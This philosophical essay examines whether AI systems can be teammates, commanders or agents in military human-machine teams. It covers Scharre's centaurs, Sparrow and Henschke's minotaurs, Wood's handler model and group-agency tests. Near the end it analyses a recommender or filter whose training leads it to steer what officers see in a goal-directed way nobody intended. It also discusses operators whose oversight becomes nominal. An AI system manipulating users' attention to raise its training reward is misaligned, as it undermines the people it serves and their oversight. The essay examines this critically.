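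The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues in *Walking Together* (1990) that a team's members must also owe one another something. If two people are walking together and one turns for home without a word, the other is entitled to object, but a stranger who happened to be walking alongside is not. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which the two people make by showing each other that they are ready to be committed together. Neither can then cancel it alone.

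Machines do badly by this standard. The officer may be unwise to switch off the planning program halfway through a search, but she has no agreement with it to break or be released from. If the program stops partway through, she can complain to the manufacturer, but it makes no sense to reproach the program. Engineers could make it warn her before dropping a task and wait for her consent. This would be useful and would copy the outward behaviour of a committed partner, but it would not make the program answerable to her.

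Bratman thinks that such obligations usually accompany shared intention but aren't essential to it. His conditions therefore allow a machine teammate in principle, while Gilbert's exclude one until machines can have obligations to others and be owed them in return. Gilbert's view seems closer to the truth in a platoon, because a soldier who leaves her post without warning has wronged the others even if they hold the position without her.

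### The case for tools

In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass judged robots by standards from research on human teams, whose members share goals, put the group's needs before their own, and understand the task and one another's roles in similar ways. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people would find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. The argument is strongest on self-sacrifice, because a robot that enters a burning building has not put the group's needs before its own if it had nothing at stake. Groom and Nass advised designing groups around the differences between people and robots instead of copying human teams.

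Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, accept some talk of partnership but distinguish between different senses of it. They ask whether the person and the machine share a goal, and whether people have fully anticipated what the machine may do.

| Kind of interaction | Shared goal | Machine's range of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Fully or partly anticipated |
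| Collaboration | Yes, defined by the human | Fully anticipated |
| Cooperation | Yes, defined by the human | Not fully anticipated |

Schmidt and Loidolt count collaboration and cooperation as weak partnership. Strong or "social" partnership, modeled on two people acting together, requires parties who are generally on a par. They argue that even a machine with human autonomy would not thereby be a partner in the strong sense. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", for example, the robots gain full independence and use it to overthrow their makers.

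Weak partnership is easy to achieve. Schmidt and Loidolt use "agent" broadly, for anything that takes over some control of a situation by following rules it could fail to meet. A wind-up toy does not qualify, but an electric toy car programmed to steer in certain circumstances does. A thermostat also seems to qualify. It "shares" its owner's goal of a warm room only in that somebody built it to serve that goal, which is also the only sense in which the classifier shares the officer's goal. If a thermostat is a weak partner, an army that calls its software a partner has told us very little about the software.

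The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" for practical reasons. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he recommends designing "supertools", which extend what people can do and leave them in charge. He argues that the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases or reading sensors no human has, and that it obscures who is responsible. He also thinks people can keep their control as automation increases. For example, a digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer decides what to photograph and can override the settings.

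The camera is a good example of how a machine can be advanced and still be a tool. The planning program is harder to classify as a tool, because it may change the drone's route several times before the officer looks at it again. She needs to know what it will do while she is busy and what she will have to do for it. Designers of such systems have borrowed the vocabulary of teams largely for this reason.

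### Interdependence without a shared mind

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) start from interdependence in *Coactive Design*. They break a job into parts and ask who can do each part, who could help, and what each would need from the other, rather than asking what a machine can do alone. Some dependence is unavoidable, as when only a drone can see behind a warehouse. Dependence can also be optional but useful. For example, a program could find a route unaided, but a person who knows that a certain street floods could improve it.

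Under this analysis, the design must let each party observe the other's state, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary. Designers can meet these requirements without settling whether the machine has intentions. The officer working with the planning program might need a display of the drone's fuel and current task, a map of its route for the next ten minutes, and a way to put a street off limits without taking over the flying.

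Johnson's team used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which people operated simulated robots in disaster tasks. The team placed first of 26. We can't tell from one contest how much of that result came from the method and how much from the engineers' skill. But the method does identify faults that a test of the machine alone would miss, such as a route display that updates only after the drone has turned.

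Bradshaw has also questioned whether autonomy is a property of machines. Schmidt and Loidolt quote him and his colleagues as calling it "an idealized characterization" of how a machine, its work and its situation fit together. A drone that needs no help over open country may need constant help in a city, even with the same software.

Human-factors researchers have put machines into team roles that people normally fill. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared 30 three-person crews flying a simulated drone. The navigator and photographer were human participants in every crew. The pilot was a computer model of human cognition in some crews, another participant in others, and a trained experimenter in the rest. Crews with the synthetic pilot did as well on the mission overall as crews made up entirely of participants, though they processed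 targets less efficiently. Crews with the experimenter did better than both.

A machine can therefore fill a place in a crew, which is what the thinner notion of a team requires. This does not show that the machine has joined the crew in Gilbert's sense. The synthetic pilot and the experimenter filled the same role, so the difference between them shows that being a good teammate involved more than flying the aircraft. Part of it was probably giving the others information at the right moment.

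*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) uses a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to argue that AI can act as a teammate. Participants developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Individuals with AI produced ideas as good as those of pairs without it. This is good evidence that AI can replace some of what a colleague contributes. That alone doesn't make AI a teammate, since a good reference library might replace some of it too.

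### What the word does to people

Nass tested the effect of team membership long before his paper with Groom. In *Can Computers Be Teammates?* (1996), he, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon had 56 people work on a problem with a computer. The researchers told some of them that their result would depend on the computer's performance as well as their own. These people saw the computer as more similar to themselves, rated its information as better and friendlier, and changed their answers to agree with it more often. A shared team identity without this dependence had no such effect.

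People will treat a computer as a teammate if they think their fate is linked to its, even a computer with the abilities of 1996. It should worry an army that people agreed more with a computer they saw as a teammate, even though its information was no better. If officers give more weight to a classifier's labels because their commander has introduced it as a member of the team, their decisions have changed even though they have learned nothing new about the vehicle being classified.

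In a more recent pair of experiments by James Walliser and colleagues (2019), presenting an automated partner as a teammate instead of a tool made people feel better about working with it but did not improve performance. An exercise in which the partners clarified roles and goals did improve it. This supports Johnson's approach over the teammate metaphor, since the exercise gave people information about who would do what, and an army can provide that without calling the machine a teammate.

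### Centaurs and the gun that waits

Military writers usually take teaming for granted and argue about who is in charge. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, did most to popularise the view that people should lead, as the human head does in a centaur. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) argued that machine intelligence is "brittle" because it can outperform people at a narrow task but fails badly outside the conditions it was built for. He concluded that the best system would combine it with more adaptable human intelligence, and offered chess as the model.

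Scharre's main military example is C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), a rapid-firing gun that protects bases. Radar and computers find the incoming round and aim the gun at it. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the main reply to him, note that the system could destroy targets without human supervision. US doctrine nonetheless requires an operator to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of shooting at friendly forces.

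Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the operator as both a moral agent, who judges whether to fire, and a fail-safe, who can stop the system when it malfunctions. The report compares her to a circuit breaker in a financial market. Because the gun needs her approval each time it fires, one error does not turn into a series of unintended attacks.

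A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly attacking each friendly aircraft or vehicle it encounters would make about 200 wrongful attacks over two million encounters. An operator who stopped nine out of ten of these attacks would reduce the number to 20. As with complementarity, the benefit depends on the operator recognising when the machine is wrong.

It also depends on her not approving by reflex. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft. CNAS attributes this partly to "unwarranted trust" in automation and warns that the same attitude would leave C-RAM with a human in the loop "in name only". It recommends training that makes operators exercise judgement and a culture that holds them responsible.

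The centaur is a slightly odd image for this arrangement, because the computer detects, tracks and aims, and the gun does the physical work. The operator is only a minor part of the head and no part of the body. Her job is to allow or refuse each shot. Whether she leads depends on whether she ever refuses when she should. A low refusal rate doesn't settle this, because a good machine would give her few reasons to refuse. To find out, the army would have to include friendly aircraft in exercises and count how many she stopped the gun from firing on.

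At least 30 countries also have defensive systems that can operate with the human on the loop, for attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. CNAS also discusses what a vehicle should do if it loses contact with its controllers. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people have already authorised. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited lethal force in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets on its own. Commanders choose among these settings in advance, and so decide who will lead when nobody can reach the vehicle.

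### Minotaurs

Sparrow and Henschke call a team a "minotaur" when its human members work under the control, supervision or command of AI, after the creature of Greek myth with a bull's head on a man's body. They predict that in many kinds of fighting, minotaurs will be more common than centaurs, the teams in which people direct the machines.

Sparrow and Henschke start from an old observation in computer science that tasks people find hard, such as chess, turned out to be easier for machines than tasks any child can do, such as picking up a toy in a cluttered room. They think AI is already better at the mental work most relevant to fighting than robots are at the physical work, and is improving faster. They conclude that it will often be easier to replace the person who chooses targets than the people who load the gun.

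They point out that drones make this difference easy to miss, because the air has few obstacles and a drone seldom has to handle objects. On land, machines must cope with mud, rubble and stairs. At sea, software could choose routes and rank targets, but people still have to load weapons and service engines. They accept that judging whether a target is lawful can require context, but reply that context sometimes makes the judgement easier. In a particular battle, for example, every enemy tank or submarine may be a legitimate target.

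Software manages human workers in two civilian cases, Amazon's warehouses and long-haul trucking. In the warehouses, it determines what to ship and directs workers, through handheld devices, to the items they must collect and the shelves that hold them. Goods are stored wherever that saves time, so workers could not find them without the software. In trucking, software assigns each driver's loads, destinations and routes. Sensors report the driver's speed and performance, and some systems impose penalties automatically.

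The claim about robotics dates from 2023, and both civilian cases have changed since. In May 2025 Amazon presented Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, and said it could handle about three quarters of the types of items its warehouses store. That month the American company Aurora began carrying commercial freight in Texas in driverless trucks, though it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat. So by 2026 the claim has exceptions even in the jobs Sparrow and Henschke chose. It remains more plausible for an infantry squad, because motorways and warehouses are orderly, and demonstrations there are weak evidence that a robot could carry ammunition through a ruined building. AI has also moved far beyond the systems of 2023, so machines' physical skills may still lag behind their reasoning even though both have improved.

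The state of robotics matters less to the question of who leads than Sparrow and Henschke's argument suggests. If robots stay clumsy, teams will still need people for physical work. More dexterous robots may reduce that need, but they would not put people back in command. Sparrow and Henschke themselves warn that software good enough to guide a robot through a battlefield might also be better at strategy. To conclude that machines will lead, they need to show that armies will let machines make the decisions.

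They give two main reasons to think so. One is that when both sides use fast machines, the side that waits for a person to choose each target may lose. This is convincing for missile defence but less so elsewhere. CNAS notes that people attacking on foot give a defender time to authorise fire, and that a homing missile needs human approval only for its target, not for its flight. Speed also brings risks. ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that autonomy is most useful in the same conditions in which AI is most fragile and operators are most inclined to defer to it.

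Sparrow and Henschke's other reason is automation bias. A soldier whose headset marks a figure as a threat is unlikely to contradict it, and may be wrong to if the system uses sensor data she cannot see. They expect soldiers to start feeling bound by such advice as if it were an order, and military institutions eventually to treat it as one. They suspect this has already happened with C-RAM. If so, Scharre's model example of a centaur is actually a minotaur, with the machine directing the humans.

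People can refuse advice without being punished, which distinguishes it from an order even when they nearly always follow it. Patients, for example, usually do what their doctors recommend but are free to refuse. Whether a machine advises or commands therefore depends on how the institution treats people who override it. If an officer who overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong faces an inquiry, while one who follows it and is wrong does not, the army has in effect put the machine in command, regardless of what is written in its manuals. The trucking company with automatic penalties has gone further toward putting a machine in command than an army that only supplies a threat display.

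Sparrow and Henschke also claim that minotaurs will defeat centaurs, which would leave armies little choice but to adopt them. Their evidence comes mainly from games, which a program can learn by playing many times. They admit that simulations do not yet represent weapons, terrain and people accurately enough for a program to learn war this way. Their claim is a forecast, though the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some support for it in tasks where the AI outperforms the human.

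### Being sent into battle by a machine

Sparrow and Henschke think there are strong moral reasons in favour of minotaurs. Identifying targets faster could prevent friendly-fire deaths, commanders should not expose their troops to needless risk, and a country fighting for a just cause has reason to want to win. But they worry about what it would mean to give a machine this power over people.

An AI commander might waste soldiers' lives, for instance by using them to clear the way for a more valuable robot. A record of victories with fewer casualties would answer doubts about its competence, but a moral objection would remain. Immanuel Kant held that people must never be treated merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could show a soldier the respect this requires. A related objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree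 when they live at the mercy of another's arbitrary power. A machine's power may always be arbitrary in this sense, because the machine cannot take part in giving and answering reasons.

Sparrow and Henschke find merit in both objections but note that human command has similar features. Recruits agree to serve purposes larger than their own, and a general may send them to their deaths without justifying it to them. But a general can be asked for reasons afterwards and can be moved by a subordinate's complaint, which makes human command different in the way Gilbert's account would predict. Sparrow and Henschke also report an intuition that putting people under a machine's command implies that machines are worth more than people, and they leave the question of responsibility mostly to law.

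They concede that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is exaggerated, since a team may divide its tasks in many ways and who leads depends on where one draws the team's boundary. In *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (Scharre and Sparrow, 2023), a podcast discussion, Sparrow gives the example of Uber, where an algorithm tells drivers where to go but people run the company that owns it. An AI squad leader might similarly report to a human captain. The distinction still matters, but it has to be applied to particular decisions rather than to the team as a whole. A captain's authority over the whole attack does not help a private who wants to question why the software has sent her through a particular door.

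In the same discussion, Scharre agreed that physical work had proved harder for machines than many people expected. He also conceded that human-machine teams were no longer the best chess players, because "the human just gets in the way". In 2015 he had called such teams the cutting edge of chess and told armies to learn from them. He now mentioned Kasparov's alternative, the "shepherd", who chooses the right program for a job instead of working with it on each move.

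His main answer was that performance need not settle the matter. For some tasks, such as driving, society may care only about which driver is safer. For others, it should ask whether people ought to decide even if machines could do it better, and he sees decisions about the use of force as the essence of the military profession. He also argued that adoption is a choice, since China and the United States use facial recognition very differently. This is a sound reply to the claim that minotaurs are inevitable, but it changes the case for centaurs from a prediction that they will win to an argument that people should lead, even though performance might suffer. An army that accepts this argument needs to say how much performance it is willing to give up.

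Sparrow answered that competition makes such restraint difficult, especially if an enemy has adopted AI command or seems to have. He also doubted that an army could keep human generals in reserve, because they would lose their skills without practice. But he said that nobody should start a war on a machine's choice, and Scharre accepted this as a good example of a decision that should stay with people.

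### Handlers and dogs

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, thinks the centaur misdescribes the relationship for a different reason. A centaur's human and animal parts are fused, so the horse's legs carry out the man's will. An opaque AI system may instead carry out processes that nobody intended at that moment, or that go against its operator's wishes. People also trust an extension of themselves differently from something that can surprise them. The person who works with such a system often manages and directs it without controlling it from moment to moment. Wood proposes that this person is best understood as a handler, like a soldier with a combat assault dog.

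Handlers also cannot see why a dog does what it does, but they learn when it is likely to misbehave. Training shapes a dog's behavior as much as its build does. Two Labradors may both fetch on command, but one trained for hunting will bolt after the object, while a guide dog will first keep its owner out of danger. Wood concludes that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency, and draws practical consequences for each stage of a system's life.

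Handlers should take part in training the system and try to trick or break it, so that they learn how it fails. In the field, an officer may order a handler to use the system, but the handler must judge whether conditions permit it and refuse if they don't. Afterwards, handlers should help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in retraining. Wood also uses the model to argue that handlers are responsible for what their systems do. These proposals improve on the phrase "in the loop", which describes only a human's position, because they specify what she needs to have done before she can supervise anything.

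Wood acknowledges that the comparison between dogs and AI fails in places. A fault in a networked AI can spread to many vehicles at once, while a dog's mistake doesn't usually spread to other dogs. Dogs err from fear or frenzy, and machines from programming errors, bad or poisoned data and electronic attack, so handlers have to watch for different signs. Wood also doubts that an AI could be sincere, as a dog can.

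Attachment is a problem because handlers must be willing to lose the machine. Wood cites a 2009 news report about soldiers who used robots to dispose of bombs. One brought in a broken robot with tears in his eyes and asked whether the repair shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. The danger in these cases was that soldiers accepted robots too completely as teammates, whereas Groom and Nass had predicted that people would reject them. Wood suggests keeping the software separate from the vehicle, so that a soldier can lose the vehicle without losing the system he knows.

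Familiarity with a machine is a less reliable guide to its behaviour than Wood's argument requires. A handler can learn to read the signs of fear in a dog, but the classifier displays 0.87 in the same way whether or not the truck resembles its training images. A handler may also misjudge a system after a software update because she learned its behaviour from the previous version. Wood acknowledges that predicting behaviour takes some technical knowledge as well as familiarity, and that human-machine teams need more empirical study. His proposal to have handlers present during training would be hard to apply to a large commercial model trained before the army buys it, though handlers could still take part in the army's own testing and adaptation.

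He concludes that handlers should treat AI systems as teammates and collaborators, not as tools. He reasons that it is risky, and perhaps negligent, to treat something opaque and unpredictable as if it were a hammer. He says it does not matter whether the systems really are agents, because his claim is about how handlers should view them.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the risk. Many things that are neither simple tools like hammers nor collaborators demand caution, such as unstable explosives or an ageing aircraft, and a crew can learn an aircraft's quirks without thinking that it is pursuing a goal with them. Wood also asks handlers to understand that the systems are not agents while viewing them as agents with whom they collaborate. He wants people to hold this view "authentically", which requires more than a useful habit of speech, such as sailors calling a ship "she". Sincerely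 believing that a machine is a collaborator can lead people to risk their lives for it, as the robot's rescuer did under fire.

The handler's duties do not depend on seeing the machine as a collaborator. She can learn how the system fails, refuse to release it in conditions she does not trust, and take charge of the decision while believing that it is a dangerous and complicated piece of equipment. Wood himself says that handlers "call the shots". If so, "collaborator" suggests a common purpose that the relationship doesn't need and that the machine, by his own account, may be unable to share.

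## Agency of the whole: whether the pair is itself an agent

People can work well as a team without forming another agent. When two strangers lift the wreckage off a driver, we can explain what happens without a third agent. A company seems different, because it can pursue a takeover for years while its directors come and go, and its rivals can plan against it without knowing who sits on its board. On the strongest reading of "hybrid intelligence", the officer and the classifier together form an agent in the way a company seems to. The classifier's failure as a teammate does not rule this out, because an agent's parts need not be agents themselves, just as a person has aims although no single neuron does.

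### The argument for hybrid agency

The argument has three premises:

1. Anything that has aims and a picture of the world, and acts on the second to serve the first, is an agent.
2. Some human-machine pairs meet this condition as wholes.
3. Treating such a pair as an agent predicts things that a description of its members misses.

If all three premises are true, some pairs are agents in addition to the people in them. The third premise is needed because the first two are easy to satisfy. An officer and her boots, taken as a pair, have aims and a picture of the world, but only because the officer has them.

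In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an intentional agent in much the same way as the first premise. His example is a person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there. The definition does not mention a brain or consciousness. He thinks agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and that a group agent is in effect an AI system whose hardware is social. A group of people and computers would mix two kinds of hardware, which makes the second premise look plausible. But he sets aside drones flown by remote pilots as "hybrid systems", so he does not settle the cases closest to the officer's.

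The theory of group agents that Christian List relies on comes from *Group Agency* (2011), which he wrote with Philip Pettit. The main reason to believe in such agents is that social scientists need them to explain behaviour. Economists explain a firm's prices by its pursuit of profit, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. If the best explanation of something's behaviour has to treat it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one, just as physicists believe in gravity because they need it to explain how things move.

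This reasoning applies only to groups that the label "agent" helps explain. It excludes pedestrians on a street. It also excludes striking workers and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need, although they coordinate and may share intentions. List holds that in these cases only the individuals are agents. So a human-machine team might not be an agent even if the machine met all of Bratman's conditions for shared intention.

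A group agent's views can differ from those of its members. A headquarters that votes separately on each condition for a lawful attack may approve an attack that every member thinks unlawful, a result known as the discursive dilemma. The members' votes and the voting procedure together determine the outcome. But anyone predicting what the headquarters will do next has to look at what it has accepted, because the members' opinions of the attack would lead to the wrong prediction.

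The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a general test based on how people predict a thing's behaviour. They can do so from physical laws, from what its designers built it to do, or by assuming that it will do whatever serves its aims given its beliefs. He calls the last method the intentional stance, and it is the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves. An "intentional system", for Dennett, is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. A lectern fails the test because attributing to it a desire to stay where it is and a belief that it is already there adds nothing to what people can predict from its weight.

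For Dennett, being an intentional system just means passing this test. List treats passing it only as good evidence that the thing really has aims and a picture of the world. The difference matters for pairs, since outsiders may find a pair predictable as a unit only because they can't see inside it. An enemy who sees only the attacks might model the position behind the ridge as a single mind, whether the officer makes every decision or none.

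### Three tests for a hybrid agent

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (Philosophies, 2025) is the most direct defence of the second premise. It rejects the requirement, common in theories of joint action, that members share a mental state with the same content. Expecting a machine to internalise human values, it argues, is like expecting a calculator to appreciate the beauty of a formula. It proposes an integration test with three functional criteria: the machine must reliably act in line with the human's goals, each member must contribute abilities the other lacks, and the two must keep adjusting to each other over time.

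In one of the article's examples, a radiologist learns how far to trust an AI system's confidence levels and where it tends to go wrong, while the system uses her feedback to refine its processing. The officer and the classifier have different strengths, and the classifier serves the officer's goal, though only in the limited sense that somebody built it to. But only the officer adjusts, because the classifier's software is fixed. The pair therefore fails the integration test, though it might pass if the army retrained the classifier on her corrections.

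The article is hard to apply because it treats medical diagnosis inconsistently. It first presents doctors working with AI as a model of deep complementarity, but later says that diagnostic AI lacks the "strong equivalence" that hybrid agency requires. In strong equivalence, the two members' processes merge through continuous feedback, and the article says diagnostic AI falls short because it can't understand a patient's emotions or circumstances. The article also states that collective subjectivity is necessary for collective agency, which contradicts its main thesis and is probably a slip. The bigger difficulty is that its three criteria describe good cooperation rather than a single agent. Two violinists who have played duets for years meet all three, but List would still count them as two agents.

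Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, approach the question as complexity scientists and biologists. In their terms, each member of a pair rules out some ways things could go, and the behaviours it leaves open are its set of policies. A hybrid exists where the human's set and the machine's overlap, and it persists only as long as they keep coordinating. They distinguish hybrids by how tightly the two are coupled:

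- In an instrumental hybrid, the person selects from the machine's limited repertoire and the machine is not a viable agent in its own right. Decision-support tools belong here.
- In a co-operative hybrid, both sides have a rich set of policies and must keep them compatible, as when someone uses a language model as a collaborator.
- In an integrated hybrid, perception, control and decision-making are spread across both, with a lasting internal structure. Future brain-computer interfaces are an example.

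The officer and the classifier pass this overlap test, but only as an instrumental hybrid, in which the officer still makes the decisions. The test is not meant to be hard to pass. Two commuters who meet on the same narrow road every morning and both keep left have overlapping policies and sustained coordination, but they do not form an agent. Overlap is a relation between two things, so it takes a further argument to show that the pair is itself an agent.

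Solé and colleagues do give a separate measure of agency, which they base on survival. Let $V_t$ be a number for how far a system is from breaking down at time $t$, given its own state and that of its environment. Let $\pi$ be its policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses actions. The system's expected viability over a period $T$ is

$$J(\pi) = \int_0^T \mathbb{E}\left[V_t \mid \pi\right]dt,$$

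and its agency is $\left|\partial J/\partial \pi\right|$, which is how strongly its own choices affect its prospects of survival. A bacterium scores well, because it dies if it swims the wrong way. The classifier scores close to zero, since engineers can copy, pause or restore it whatever labels it gives. For the pair, somebody would first have to say what counts as its breaking down. If the army dissolves pairs that make too many mistakes, the pair's choices do affect its survival, but the same is true of any product that a shop stops stocking when it sells badly. The measure also gives odd results for people. A bedridden patient whose nurses would keep her alive whatever she chose would have little agency, however carefully she arranged her affairs.

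### The causal test

The third proposal is the most exact. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as anything that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm is an agent by this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

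Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

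compared with 0.30 if it heads left. Now suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and let the mouse find this out over repeated trials. The two figures swap, and a mouse that is an agent starts heading left.

Such experiments can also reveal an agent's goals. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that uses the results of such interventions to identify which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which belong to the same agent. They prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and can respond to the interventions.

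By this test, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would go on switching the heater as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Most trained software is like the thermostat, because it would behave differently only after retraining.

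Suppose the road past the warehouse becomes the only route for ambulances, so a wreck there now leads to deaths. Once the officer is told, she attacks fewer vehicles, but the frozen classifier labels them as before. In a detailed model that represents the label and her decision separately, she is an agent and the classifier is not, unless the model also includes the company that would retune it. In a coarser model that contains only the pair's final verdict and its effects, the verdict changes when its effects do. The pair therefore counts as one agent, but the officer and her boots would too by the same test.

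Kenton and colleagues accept that the number of agents in a system can depend on how finely it is modelled. They analyse a learning system in which an "actor" picks whichever action a "critic" scores highest, while the critic learns to predict the reward. A detailed model of the system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser one contains a single agent pursuing the reward, and they regard both as accurate. They also warn that the level of detail may affect whether their method for identifying agents finds any at all. A human operator who always takes the action a learning system scores highest would be in the actor's position.

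When a human and a robot have exactly the same goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error to fix in later work, since there are plainly two agents. Under the integration test, by contrast, alignment between the members' goals is one sign of a joint agent. The two accounts therefore differ on perfect alignment. Kenton and colleagues have the better case, because two parents who want exactly the same thing for their child are still two people, and each can know something the other doesn't.

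### Objections to the pair as an agent

Solé and colleagues call the agency of artificial systems "derived" because people set the systems' objectives from outside. List answers a related worry with the analogy that parents do much to shape their children, who still grow up to be distinct agents. Companies also get their first aims from their founders. These cases show that an aim's origin doesn't matter, but they help less when someone else still controls the aim. An adult keeps her aims when her parents change theirs, whereas the pair's aims change as soon as the officer changes hers. The integration test requires the human to keep control over the system's goals. That is a sensible precaution, but if the pair's goals always follow the human's, the pair has no goals of its own.

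Critics from the phenomenological tradition, which studies experience from the inside, object that the pair has no consciousness and so no point of view. They add that the human and the machine can't understand each other as two people can, which leaves only a person using a tool. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* replies that even conscious people who act together keep separate experiences, so joint agency can't depend on merging them. That seems right, and companies, if they are agents, also act without merging their members' experiences. But an agent also needs a point of view in a practical sense, meaning somewhere to bring its information together, notice contradictions and settle what it will act on. A company uses board minutes, accounts and audits for this. For the officer and the classifier, the label and the patrol report come together only in the officer's head.

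Any boundary around the pair also looks arbitrary. The classifier's labels depend on the company that built it, the people who labelled its training images, and the commanders who set the rules for its use. Solé and colleagues face the same problem with xenobots, small robots made of living cells, whose "system" arguably includes the experimenters and the AI tools that design them. The article in Philosophies would count a component as a member only if the system can't process information without it and it is inseparable from the rest. The training data meet the first condition, but the classifier fails the second if the army can easily replace it with a competitor's product.

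A vague boundary does not by itself rule out the pair being an agent. Nobody can say exactly where a company ends and its contractors begin, or which molecules belong to a cat. Someone who follows Dennett can draw the boundary wherever it gives the best predictions, but in the officer's case that is unlikely to be around the pair. To predict the next decision, one would study the officer, and to predict the next year of decisions, one would study the battalion that trains her, writes her orders and buys her software.

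Agents can be short-lived, so the pair could still be one even though it dissolves whenever the officer logs off. A jury exists for a few days, and it can still weigh evidence and reach a verdict. A person remains an agent through sleep because she wakes up with the same memories and plans. The pair's lack of any comparable continuity counts against it. If another officer logs in the next morning to the same frozen software, only the first officer still has the previous day's conclusions and intentions.

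The last objection is that the human's agency already explains everything the pair does. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) similarly asks whether groups in general really exist, contrasting List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on individuals who synchronise their intentions. List would reply that it may be possible in principle to explain what a group does through its members, but that such an explanation can still miss the pattern in the group's behaviour. For example, nobody could forecast an oil company's investments from the beliefs of its 50,000 employees.

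This reply works less well for two members than for 50,000. It also shows that "describing the whole" in the third premise is ambiguous. One meaning is describing how the members are connected, which is often indispensable. For example, if a classifier set to over-report is paired with an officer who checks lightly, only someone who studies both will find the fault. The article in Philosophies gives a similar example, in which software rates applicants from some groups lower and a hiring committee stops questioning its ratings. The committee's decisions become more discriminatory than individual judgement would have been, and the article counts this as a genuine emergent property of the hybrid.

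Describing the whole can also mean attributing beliefs and aims to it, but neither example requires this stronger reading of the premise. An investigator can fully explain the hiring decisions without supposing that the committee and its software together wanted to discriminate. The article notes that a hybrid could have a stable error rate even if nobody can trace its individual decisions, but so can a thermometer, which has no beliefs or aims. Most of the evidence that pairs behave in surprising ways supports only the weaker reading, which engineers already accept when they test a whole system instead of its components. Supporting the stronger reading requires a case in which behavior can be predicted from the whole's aims but not from the members' aims.

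### Four harder cases

The officer and the frozen classifier are an easy case. Other arrangements divide the accounts more sharply.

| Arrangement | Group agency | Integration test | Overlap test | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and frozen classifier | Fails | Fails | Instrumental hybrid | Passes only in a coarse model |
| Person who always approves | Fails | Fails | Hybrid with weak human control | Depends on whether she would ever refuse |
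| Machine that only filters | Fails | Fails if it serves a different goal | Instrumental hybrid | The filter's training process may be a separate agent |
| Pair with years of shared memory | Borderline | Passes | Integrated hybrid | Passes in a coarse model |
| Staff of many people and AI agents | Passes if its aims outlast its members | Passes if people keep control | Co-operative hybrid | One agent in a coarse model, many in a detailed one |

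Suppose an operator has approved all 4,000 of a system's recommendations in a year. Her record doesn't show whether she would have refused a bad one. To apply the causal test, we could tell her that attacks on a certain road now endanger ambulances and see whether she starts refusing them. If she does, she was an agent all along who happened to agree with the system. If she keeps approving, the decisions come from the software and the people who maintain it. In either case the pair is not an agent of its own, though Solé and colleagues would still call it a hybrid. They describe tightly coupled pairs with weak human control as "dysregulated", because errors and delusions can then reinforce themselves. Their examples are people who have become over-attached to a flattering chatbot, so the term fits a bored operator only loosely.

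With a filter, the software chooses which 20 of 500 video clips the officer sees, and she decides everything after that. Kenton and colleagues discuss a comparable recommender system, which its designers score on the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, hoping that changing the user's opinions won't raise its score. But if they built the model from past users' behaviour, the score still reflects how people react to what the system shows them, and training adapts the system to those reactions. It then influences people in a goal-directed way, though nobody intended this.

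An army could build its filter in the same way, from records of which clips officers opened. If seeing burning vehicles made officers open more clips of them, the retrained filter would show more of them. On the causal test, the filter and its training process form one agent, and the officer is a separate agent in the world that the filter acts on. Their goals differ, even though they look like close partners from the outside. The filter's training rewards opened clips, while the officer wants to know what is happening on the road.

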